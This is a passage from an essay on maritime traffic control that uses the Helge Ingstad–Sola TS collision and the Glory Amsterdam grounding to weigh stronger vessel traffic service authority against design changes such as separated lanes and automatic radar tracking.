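A stronger service would still depend on what its staff notice. In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS*, which had just left an oil terminal north of Bergen. The frigate later sank, though everyone aboard survived. More than an hour before the collision, it had told the traffic service at Fedje that it was coming, but it was not broadcasting its position by AIS. Its officers thought the tanker's lights belonged to something stationary near the terminal.

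The tanker's pilot saw the frigate on radar and asked the service what it was. The operator did not know at first, and by the time he or she answered, the ships were very close. Norwegian accident investigators concluded that the service had not been monitoring the frigate properly. It therefore gave neither ship timely information and did not organise the traffic so that the tanker could leave safely. The frigate's crew also made serious mistakes.

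Supporters of stronger control can point out that the service knew about both ships and could have kept them apart. At 17 knots the frigate covered almost three miles in ten minutes, so briefly holding the tanker at its berth would have let the frigate pass. Sceptics can reply that the centre already had the power to make the tanker wait, and did not use it because the operator had lost track of the frigate. In a set of slides, Porathe treats the collision as a failure of design, and compares a fairway that has a single centre line with one that separates ships going in opposite directions. Separate lanes might have helped here without relying on anyone at Fedje to notice the danger.

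In 2017 the bulk carrier *Glory Amsterdam* dragged its anchor in a storm off Germany, and every attempt to secure it failed before it ran aground 1.6 miles from the coast. According to Janssen and colleagues, German investigators listed among the possible factors that the roles of the traffic service and the national command for maritime emergencies were not distinct enough. Authority to direct the ship would not have made its anchor hold, but a clear rule about who was in charge might have saved time. An uncrewed ship would need such a rule even more, because its remote operations centre would be a third organisation involved in the emergency.

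The operator at Fedje did not know in time which ship the frigate was, so the power to order it to turn would have been of little use. A more modest change might have worked. If software had tracked every radar echo automatically, and the centre had refused to clear the tanker *Sola TS* while a fast, unidentified ship was heading down the fairway, the tanker would probably still have been at its berth when the frigate passed.
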